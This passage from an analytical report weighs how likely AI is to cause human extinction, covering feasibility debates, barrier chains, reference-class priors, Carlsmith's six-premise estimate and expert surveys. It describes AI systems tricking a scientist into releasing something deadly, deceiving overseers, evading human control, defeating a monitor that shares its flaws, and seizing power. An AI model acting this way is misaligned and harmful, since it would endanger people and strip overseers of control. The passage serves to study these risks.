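Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, answers that AI would not have to do the physical work. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and Larsen finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking someone into making and releasing something deadly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI system might not need a person if it could use an automated laboratory.

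These answers address an AI system's lack of hands better than they address the difficulty of the work. A deceived scientist would face the same problems of order and conditions that Xing describes, unless the AI system could solve them in advance. Xing's comparison with drug development shows that these problems are hard, but not that every future system will fail to solve them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill everyone except its own members, gives some support to both sides. Its members made a nerve agent and killed people with it, which shows that legal controls can fail. But their attempt to use anthrax as a weapon failed, and their attacks remained local.

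In the same story, Soares sees a danger in robots that can build power plants and factories, including factories for more robots, because AI systems could then survive without people. The reporters note that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid robots, a less ambitious goal than robots that build one another. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can disprove the extinction claims, and points out that nuclear facilities are physically separate from the public internet. Soares replies that he is worried about a system that could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons.

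Xing describes appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence as "handwaving". Xing considers them acceptable in a debate but argues that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

### Links and barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki set out such a chain in October 2026. It starts with a hazardous process involving AI, which then affects the real world. The effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, and the result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Efforts to preserve life or to recover then fail, and humanity reaches one of the three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Some stages may happen together, and some routes skip stages, but each step from one stage to the next needs its own evidence.

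The table lists the barriers to killing everyone that Sienicki and Sienicki describe for a misaligned system, with examples of what researchers could measure at each.

| Barrier | How it might fail | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system pursues something its makers did not intend | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
| Evaluation | Tests miss an ability, or miss what several components can do together | Differences between test results and behaviour in use |
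| Containment | Operators grant wide access because it is convenient | What the system can do with each added tool or permission |
| Governance | A company sees the risk but deploys because it expects rivals to | How quickly institutions act on a warning |
| Intervention | The warning comes too late, or essential services depend on the system | How often people detect and stop a problem in time |
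| Preservation | No group survives with the means to live and reproduce | How well essential functions survive a local disruption |

Evidence about one barrier is easy to mistake for evidence about the whole route. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance that some future system will evade human control, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies if it does. The chance of extinction by this route is then 1 in 20,000. If a system does evade control, the estimate only doubles, to 1 in 10,000, because the analyst has learned nothing about the later barriers. The event would still be alarming and justify a strong response. An analyst who thought extinction nearly certain once control was lost would instead go from about 50% to nearly 100%. The two analysts disagree mostly about what happens after control fails, and laboratory experiments on shutdown or deception can't settle that.

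The same caution applies to research on infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical models in which a failure in one network spreads to another that depends on it, as a power cut might disrupt communications. These models support the idea that local damage can become widespread, but not that people who live far from any power grid would die.

Counting barriers can also make the risk look too low, because even six safeguards may share a weakness. If a company uses one AI model to do a job and a copy of it to monitor the work, a single flaw could defeat both. A communications failure could likewise prevent people from switching a system off and from organising relief afterwards.

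### Sudden and slow routes

The chain can unfold quickly or over decades. Kasirzadeh calls these the decisive and accumulative routes. The decisive route begins with one superintelligent system, whose effects reach every part of society and accelerate in a single direction. As the system gains computing power, it becomes more capable and can obtain still more, which leaves people with fewer ways to intervene. The accumulative route begins with many ordinary AI systems that each do limited damage in some part of society. The damage spreads along particular connections, and the separate problems gradually make one another worse.

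Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Years of fake media, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses have weakened institutions and destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer believe what their governments tell them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single system intended any of this or had the power to cause it.

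Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation. COVID-19 is the example given, since it began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but a weak reason to think it would kill everyone. If connections transmit the damage, the least connected people are the most likely to survive, and a few thousand of them might be enough for humanity to continue. RAND's point about vulnerable survivors helps the argument a little, since a later disaster might kill them, but that disaster would need its own explanation.

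The accumulative route is therefore more convincing as a path to irreversible collapse or disempowerment than to extinction. The decisive route better explains how the last people would die, because a superintelligent system that controlled the physical world could pursue survivors or make the planet uninhabitable. Its weak point is the assumption that such a system will exist and gain that control.

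### Comparison with other causes

ÓhÉigeartaigh surveys the main proposed causes of human extinction and finds that most could be catastrophic without being likely to kill everyone.

| Cause | How bad it could be | Reason to doubt extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Like the ten-kilometre object that struck 66 million years ago | Some scholars think some people would survive |
| Supervolcano | Like the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago | Humans survived Toba, and volcanologists doubt one eruption could kill everyone |
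| Climate change | Extreme warming, if feedbacks take hold | Two major reviews find the direct risk very low, though the worst cases need more study |
| Natural pandemic | The 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population | A disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them |
| Engineered pandemic | Worse than anything in nature | One assessment calls extinction extremely unlikely, but does not exclude it |
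| Nuclear war | More than 5 billion deaths, mostly from famine, in one model of a war between the US and Russia | Billions would survive even then, and other scientists predict less smoke |
| AI out of control | Large-scale changes to the environment by a system indifferent to people | Many research leaders consider it highly unlikely |

Unlike an asteroid or another natural cause, a capable AI system could change its plans if its first attempt left people alive. A community that survives an asteroid impact and the cold years afterwards has escaped. A human group trying to kill everyone could also adapt, but its members would have to survive their own weapon, whereas a machine is immune to disease and doesn't need food. These differences are the best reason for treating AI as a distinct extinction threat, although they assume capabilities that sceptics doubt.

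The evidence for AI risk also differs in kind from the evidence for asteroid risk. Geologists can study craters, and astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Loss of control, which ÓhÉigeartaigh considers the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, has no precedent, so researchers have to rely mainly on expert judgement. AI has one of the clearest proposed mechanisms for killing the last survivors, but the direct evidence that this mechanism will ever operate is among the weakest.

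AI could also make other threats worse, for example by escalating a military crisis or speeding up dangerous biological research. A rater who compares causes has to avoid counting the same deaths twice. If an AI system beyond human control released an engineered disease, the rater should count the deaths under AI and exclude them from the figure for engineered pandemics.

Causes can also reinforce one another. The asteroid of 66 million years ago struck a world already stressed by huge volcanic eruptions in India. A society recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid or contain an outbreak. ÓhÉigeartaigh nevertheless considers total extinction very hard to bring about, even with several of these threats combined.

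### Possibility and warning signs

One useful result of a feasibility study like RAND's is a judgement of what is possible with known means. For AI, the evidence so far supports only the cautious judgement that nobody has described a complete and convincing route to extinction or shown that none exists. The judgement should also be dated, because RAND's doubts about disease as a route to extinction rest partly on AI's present dependence on people to run power stations and data centres, and that could change.

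The other result is a list of warning signs drawn from the requirements. For RAND's four requirements, the signs would include AI systems that pursue destructive goals, gain direct control of laboratories or chemical plants, deceive their overseers successfully, or run power and computing facilities for long periods without human help. The last deserves particular attention because automated maintenance would look like ordinary commercial progress, yet it would remove one of the strongest reasons for thinking that AI could not outlast people.

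Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since worked on more formal indicators. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which he also co-wrote, derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

None of this yields a probability. Showing that extinction is possible sets no useful minimum on its likelihood. A fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row, but the chance is so small that nobody should expect it. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. Two people could accept everything in RAND's study and still disagree, with one putting the chance of extinction this century at one in a thousand and the other at one in five, because the study doesn't estimate how likely AI systems are to acquire the four capabilities, or how often an attempt would succeed if they did.

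## Estimating likelihood by calculation: past cases and chains of premises

Analysts can estimate the likelihood of something that has never happened by counting how often similar past events ended badly. They can also break the event into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. For AI, these methods have produced figures from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and much of the difference comes from choices the analysts made before calculating.

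Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard that could end humanity or civilisation. They rated each method from "very low" to "high" on how well it uses the available evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it (accessibility), and how much it helps with policy and communication (utility). These are their ratings for the methods that calculate a number:

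| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | General reasoning about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Rates of past events, or a short chain of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of the failures that could combine to cause a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
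| Bayesian networks | A similar diagram in which each probability can depend on the others | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | An existing scientific model, pushed to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |

The top-rated method works only for hazards that scientists can already simulate, such as pandemics and climate change. Bayesian networks are also rated well, but by 2020 nobody had used one to study an existential risk directly. Beard and colleagues rate one person's opinion low to medium for rigour, and structured group procedures medium to high. Every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on opinion.

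### Counting past cases

Asteroids are among the easiest extinction threats to rate from a record of past events. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, considers an object 100 kilometres wide, ten times the width of the one that struck 66 million years ago. Its impact might make the earth uninhabitable, although exactly how it would kill everyone is uncertain. The moon has no weather to wear its craters away, so astronomers can estimate the rate of very large impacts from the number of very large craters and the age of the surface. They can then compare that rate with the asteroids they now see near the earth.

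From this evidence, Salotti estimates a 3% to 30% chance of a giant impact over the next billion years, which is between about 1 in 330 million and 1 in 33 million per century. The often-quoted figure of 1 in 300 million is close to the low end of that range. It is the chance of an impact, not of extinction, because Salotti expects enough warning for people to settle on other planets, and crater counts can't provide the probability that they would do so.

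AI has no record of past cases like the impact craters used to estimate asteroid risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism to show how an estimate can go wrong even with good data. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by about the same factor. If the pattern continued up to the whole human population, the chance of extinction from a terrorist attack would be 3 in a billion over 50 years.

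The blogger advises against taking that number very seriously. The pattern holds over about three tenfold steps in the death toll, and the calculation extends it over another seven. If attacks became 30 times rarer at each of those seven steps, instead of 10 times, the answer would be about 2,000 times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there is no good trend to extend. Any trend that was found would describe existing systems, but the worry is about future ones.

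Analysts can also disagree widely while using the same simple model. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza starts a pandemic. Both are the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance that it spreads, but they differ by a factor of more than 10 million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues against the view that there can be no probability without a record of past cases. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good argument for not ignoring a warning, but it doesn't make the rough probabilities more accurate.

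### Choosing what AI resembles

If AI has no record to calculate from, an analyst can use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to suggest its probability. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. Each class gives a prior, a starting probability to adjust using more specific evidence. The table lists the priors for a 50-year period.

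| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species with superior intelligence or abilities | Share of other species that die out | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction, given that none has yet | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
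| AI systems to date | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0% to 0.056% | 0.005% |

AGI belongs at least loosely in all five classes, yet the highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest.

The estimate can vary almost as much within a single reference class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the prior is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape that has driven a species to extinction. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, so the average per species is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Averaged over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. All three numbers are based on the same extinctions. Choosing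 between them requires deciding whether AGI would be more like the arrival of humans or the arrival of a typical clever primate, which is a large part of the original disagreement.

The class of inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, but a count of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that starts as if there had already been half an extinction and half a safe outcome. After $n$ threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

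$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

Counting seven inventions gives about 6%, and counting 81 gives about 0.6%, which is roughly the range in the table. The result depends heavily on the starting assumption and on whether, say, nuclear weapons count as one threatening invention or several.

Freitas-Groff's overall priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4% depending on the method. The same exercise suggests that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans now control, with averages of 16% to 26%. On this evidence, a large loss of human control is a good deal more likely than extinction.

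Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no past class is close enough to AI to use. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons lead to a high or low figure. That seems right, since anyone who gets a prior above 10% from this list is relying mainly on the animals that humans wiped out or on defective products, and anyone who gets one below 1 in 10,000 is treating the risk from AI as similar to the risk from an asteroid.

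### What survivors can learn from having survived

Any record that people can consult will show no human extinctions, a gap in the evidence that Beard and colleagues call the "anthropic shadow".

Suppose the natural risk of human extinction is either 1% or one in a million per century. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. The chance of surviving that long is about 2 in a billion at the higher rate (0.99 to the power of 2,000) and 99.8% at the lower rate. Yet our survival gives no reason to prefer the lower rate, because anyone alive to check the record would find that humans had survived, whichever rate was true.

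One objection is that this reasoning leaves out the fact that we exist. A person was far more likely to be born if humanity was likely to last, so being alive is itself evidence for the lower rate. Philosophers call the principle behind this objection the self-indication assumption. However, it also favours any theory that implies more people, before anyone has made any observations. A theory that implies a trillion times as many people would start with a trillionfold advantage. Many philosophers find this absurd, but the question remains unsettled.

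Another practical objection is that much of the useful evidence lies outside the shadow. An asteroid that hit the moon killed nobody, so if large impacts were common, survivors on a lucky earth would still see a heavily cratered moon. Smaller disasters and near misses also leave observers. Beard and colleagues give the example of a hazard with a 0.4% chance of occurring each year. A century of records would probably (with 67% likelihood) contain no case of it, but might well contain some near misses, which an analyst could use to make a better estimate.

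The dispute matters less for AI than for natural hazards, because computers did not exist for almost all of those 2,000 centuries. Even someone who treats survival as strong evidence can learn very little from it about the risk from AI.

The doomsday argument estimates the likelihood of extinction from the observer's position in human history alone. If the present is a random moment in that history, there is a 97.5% chance that at least a fortieth of it is still to come, which would make the future at least one thirty-ninth as long as the past. Since humanity has existed for 200,000 years, that means at least another 5,100 years. Other versions of the argument count people instead of years, and one of them gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. None of these versions uses evidence about AI. The doomsday argument is the main example of the analytical arguments that Beard and colleagues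 rate very low for rigour, though they think such arguments can help to set a prior.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) instead breaks the disaster into six premises about the period up to 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
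| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
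| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, the calculation is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate from 5.1% to more than 10%. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because people could survive the loss of power in the fifth premise. To estimate the probability of extinction along this route, a rater has to multiply by the probability that the systems would then kill everyone. If that probability is 50%, the original 5.1% becomes about 2.6%.

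Small changes to the factors can change the product a lot. If the third premise rises from 40% to 50%, the product rises by a quarter, to 6.4%. If each of the first five premises rises by 10 percentage points, the product is 12%, and if each falls by 10 points, it is 1.8%. Nobody can judge any of these premises to within 10 points, so readers should assume at least this nearly sevenfold range of uncertainty. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith admits that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed important.

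The chain is still useful because it lets people find the premise they disagree on and argue about that instead of just comparing totals. Someone who has watched AI advance since 2021 and now regards the first premise as certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises Carlsmith's total to 7.9%. Someone who thinks engineers will find it fairly easy to make AI systems safe can put the third premise at 5%, which lowers Carlsmith's total to about 0.6%.

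### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As titotal recounts it, Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, including the early states and the narrowing of the field, with a 50% chance at each, which gives about 1.6%. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been far too low.

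The most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%. But his chance of passing all six is about 27%, because a candidate who has survived the early stages is probably strong.

Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, since each one assumes the earlier premises. But people may not take that assumption seriously enough. If AI systems have already grabbed power and done a trillion dollars of damage, then safety research has probably failed and governments have probably ignored warnings, so the next step should look more likely than it does from today's world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

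Carlsmith mentions two other ways a chain of premises can mislead. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. If someone never goes above 90%, six premises give at most 53% and twelve give at most 28%, even if all of them are true. The catastrophe could also happen by a route that the premises don't describe. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound for this kind of disaster and would add a percentage point or two for other routes.

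Fault trees deal with the last problem by letting the analyst include several routes to disaster as well as multiply the probabilities of the steps along each one. If one route has a 5% chance and an independent one has a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or just under 8%. The total soon becomes high if the analyst lists many independent routes, just as it becomes low if they list many necessary steps. Bayesian networks can also represent the dependence that Silver overlooked, one reason Beard and colleagues rate them above fault trees.

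Longer chains are not necessarily worse than shorter ones, because a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion may forget how many things have to happen first. The blogger who tells the Trump story also points out that the stages of a campaign do stop most outsiders, and that anyone who had ignored them would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak support, as Carlsmith concedes, because someone who has spent months thinking in six premises will tend to pick numbers that agree with the earlier estimate.

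Carlsmith also has doubts that point towards a lower figure. The scenario is very specific, and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of Carlsmith's friends and colleagues already worry about AI, which makes it harder to judge the evidence neutrally.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" model

Carlsmith gives each premise a single probability, though informed people would give very different ones. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a forecasting-contest essay, argues that this disagreement changes the overall estimate. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes somebody invents AGI and leaves out deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

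The author then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. A single low answer lowers the product sharply, and later answers cannot raise it because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%, which a sixth step at 100% leaves unchanged. About half of the 5,000 results were therefore below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of all the results.

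Critics objected to that choice of average. A geometric mean multiplies $n$ numbers together and takes the $n$th root, which gives very low numbers a lot of influence. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a world with a 0.1% risk or in one with a 40% risk. The geometric mean is 2%. But out of 100 planets in this position, about 20 would suffer a catastrophe, so the probability to bet on is the ordinary average, 20%. The essay's own results show the same problem. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results is about 9.6%.

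The author defends the geometric mean as a reasonable way to pool different people's opinions, and argues that the spread of results matters more than any average. The second point is fair, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as a probability of catastrophe.

Random mixing also discards the correlation between each respondent's answers. Suppose one respondent answers 10% at every step and another answers 90%. Their totals are one in a million and 53%, which average about 27%. Shuffling their answers lowers the average to 1.6%, by the same arithmetic that misled Silver. The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean to about 2.3% and the ordinary average to about 17%, so the answers in this survey were correlated, but not extremely.

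The simulation does help identify which questions matter most. Answers about whether people could contain a power-seeking system separated low-risk from high-risk results more than most other answers did. They also accounted for most of the gap between the whole group and the 14 self-described experts, whose averages multiplied to 29.6%. Research on containment might therefore change the estimate more than further argument about the total.

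### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Every figure so far assumes that the method behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the chance of catastrophe is the sum of the chances in the two cases:

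$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying that rule to each term gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

A published risk calculation gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but a reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the published figure.

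The error rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals apply, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Some errors are slips in calculation. Others come from a model that omits something important. In 1954, American weapons designers overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium and set off a 15-megaton explosion when they expected 4 to 8 megatons. Errors can also come from the background theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anybody knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

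The safety case for an American particle collider contained a similar error. Before the collider began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the planet was below 2 in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the moon or the visible stars. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored survivorship bias, since only people whose planet has been lucky enough to survive can make it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but until then the safety case had relied on a flawed argument.

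The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ for a later collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far greater than the number itself.

The formula changes an estimate most when the calculated risk from AI is very low. Suppose someone extrapolates from past AI accidents and gets a 1 in 10 million chance that AI kills everyone this century. The method assumes that future systems will behave like past ones, so a reader might think there is a 20% chance that the method is unsound, and put the risk at 1% if it is. The second term is then 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, which is 20,000 times the calculated figure.

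The correction can raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's 5%. If there is a 30% chance that the argument is badly wrong, and the true risk would then be 1%, the total falls to 3.8%. If the true risk would instead be 20%, the total rises to 9.5%. The correction can only lower an extremely high estimate, for the same reason that it can only raise an extremely low one.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to bring disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also allow for the chance that their own method is wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the published estimate of one in a billion should be left unchanged, the remaining 10% still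 raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

An analyst can reduce the chance of error by finding separate arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge and so be harmless, and that if they lost their charge and were dangerous, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. Neither sceptics about AI risk nor people who think the risk is high have a set of arguments as independent as these.

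The hardest term to estimate is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is even for a particle collider. A further calculation could supply a value, but that calculation might also be wrong, so eventually someone has to estimate the value by judgement.

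## Estimating likelihood by asking experts and forecasters

When an estimate has to rest on judgement, researchers can at least collect that judgement carefully by asking many people a fixed question and recording their answers, a method called elicitation. Since 2022, for example, one exercise has produced a median (the middle answer when all are ranked) of 0.38% for a disaster before 2100, and another has produced a median of 25%. The two exercises asked different questions of different kinds of people, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

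### The main surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar threats. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for good reasoning.

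According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000. The median estimate for this happening by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. By 2030, it was 0.02% among the experts and one in a million among the superforecasters. Individual answers differed far more than the group medians did. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

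The teams argued mainly about whether advanced enough AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed to the millions of people in remote places, whom an AI system would have little reason to use resources to kill. Others replied that such a system might need to succeed only once. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). That makes sense if they believed, like RAND's researchers, that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

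The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction took place in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Most received one of three differently worded questions about extinction, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

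In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not name AI as the cause, though most attendees probably had it in mind. One respondent put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

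The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. An earlier wave, *Wave 2* (2025), had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. They answered once for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one.

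| Exercise | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, June–October 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 3% |
| Same | 88 superforecasters | Same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Survey of AI authors, autumn 2023 | 1,321 researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No time limit | 5% |
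| Same | 661 researchers | Human inability to control future advanced AI causes either of those outcomes | No time limit | 10% |
| Same | 655 researchers | Future AI advances cause either of those outcomes | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
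| Same | Experts | Same | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

No row is specifically about every human dying through loss of control. The tournament's question comes closest to that outcome but does not separate loss of control from misuse. The 10% row is about loss of control, but it includes disempowerment as well as extinction.

LEAP's outcome is much milder than extinction. (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of 272 experts with an even lower threshold, a million deaths.) To estimate the chance of extinction from LEAP's answers, a rater needs the chance that a catastrophe on that scale kills everyone. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3% for extinction, which implies a chance of about a quarter. Applying that ratio to LEAP's 2% and 10% gives 0.5% and 2.5%.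 This is rough, because the ratio comes from one group in 2022 and LEAP's answers from another in 2026, but it is much better than quoting 10% as an estimate of extinction.

### Who answers

The highest median, 25%, comes from attendees of a summit on existential risk, the people most committed to the subject. Few people build a career on preventing a disaster they consider impossible, so such a summit would produce high estimates whether or not the risk was high. The 25% figure is therefore not a neutral measure of expert opinion, though the attendees' reasoning deserves attention because they may know the arguments better than anyone else.

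A weaker version of the same problem affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these figures, along with dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One commenter suggests that an expert who agrees to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible, and it would raise the experts' median estimate.

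Only 15% of the AI authors contacted took part, which Grace and colleagues note is normal for a large expert survey. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. If those people were more likely to reply, the published medians are too high for the field as a whole, though nobody knows by how much.

People in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This may be partly because they expected AI to make the other threats worse. But some participants also seem to see the world as more fragile than others do. If so, their estimates for AI partly reflect that general outlook.

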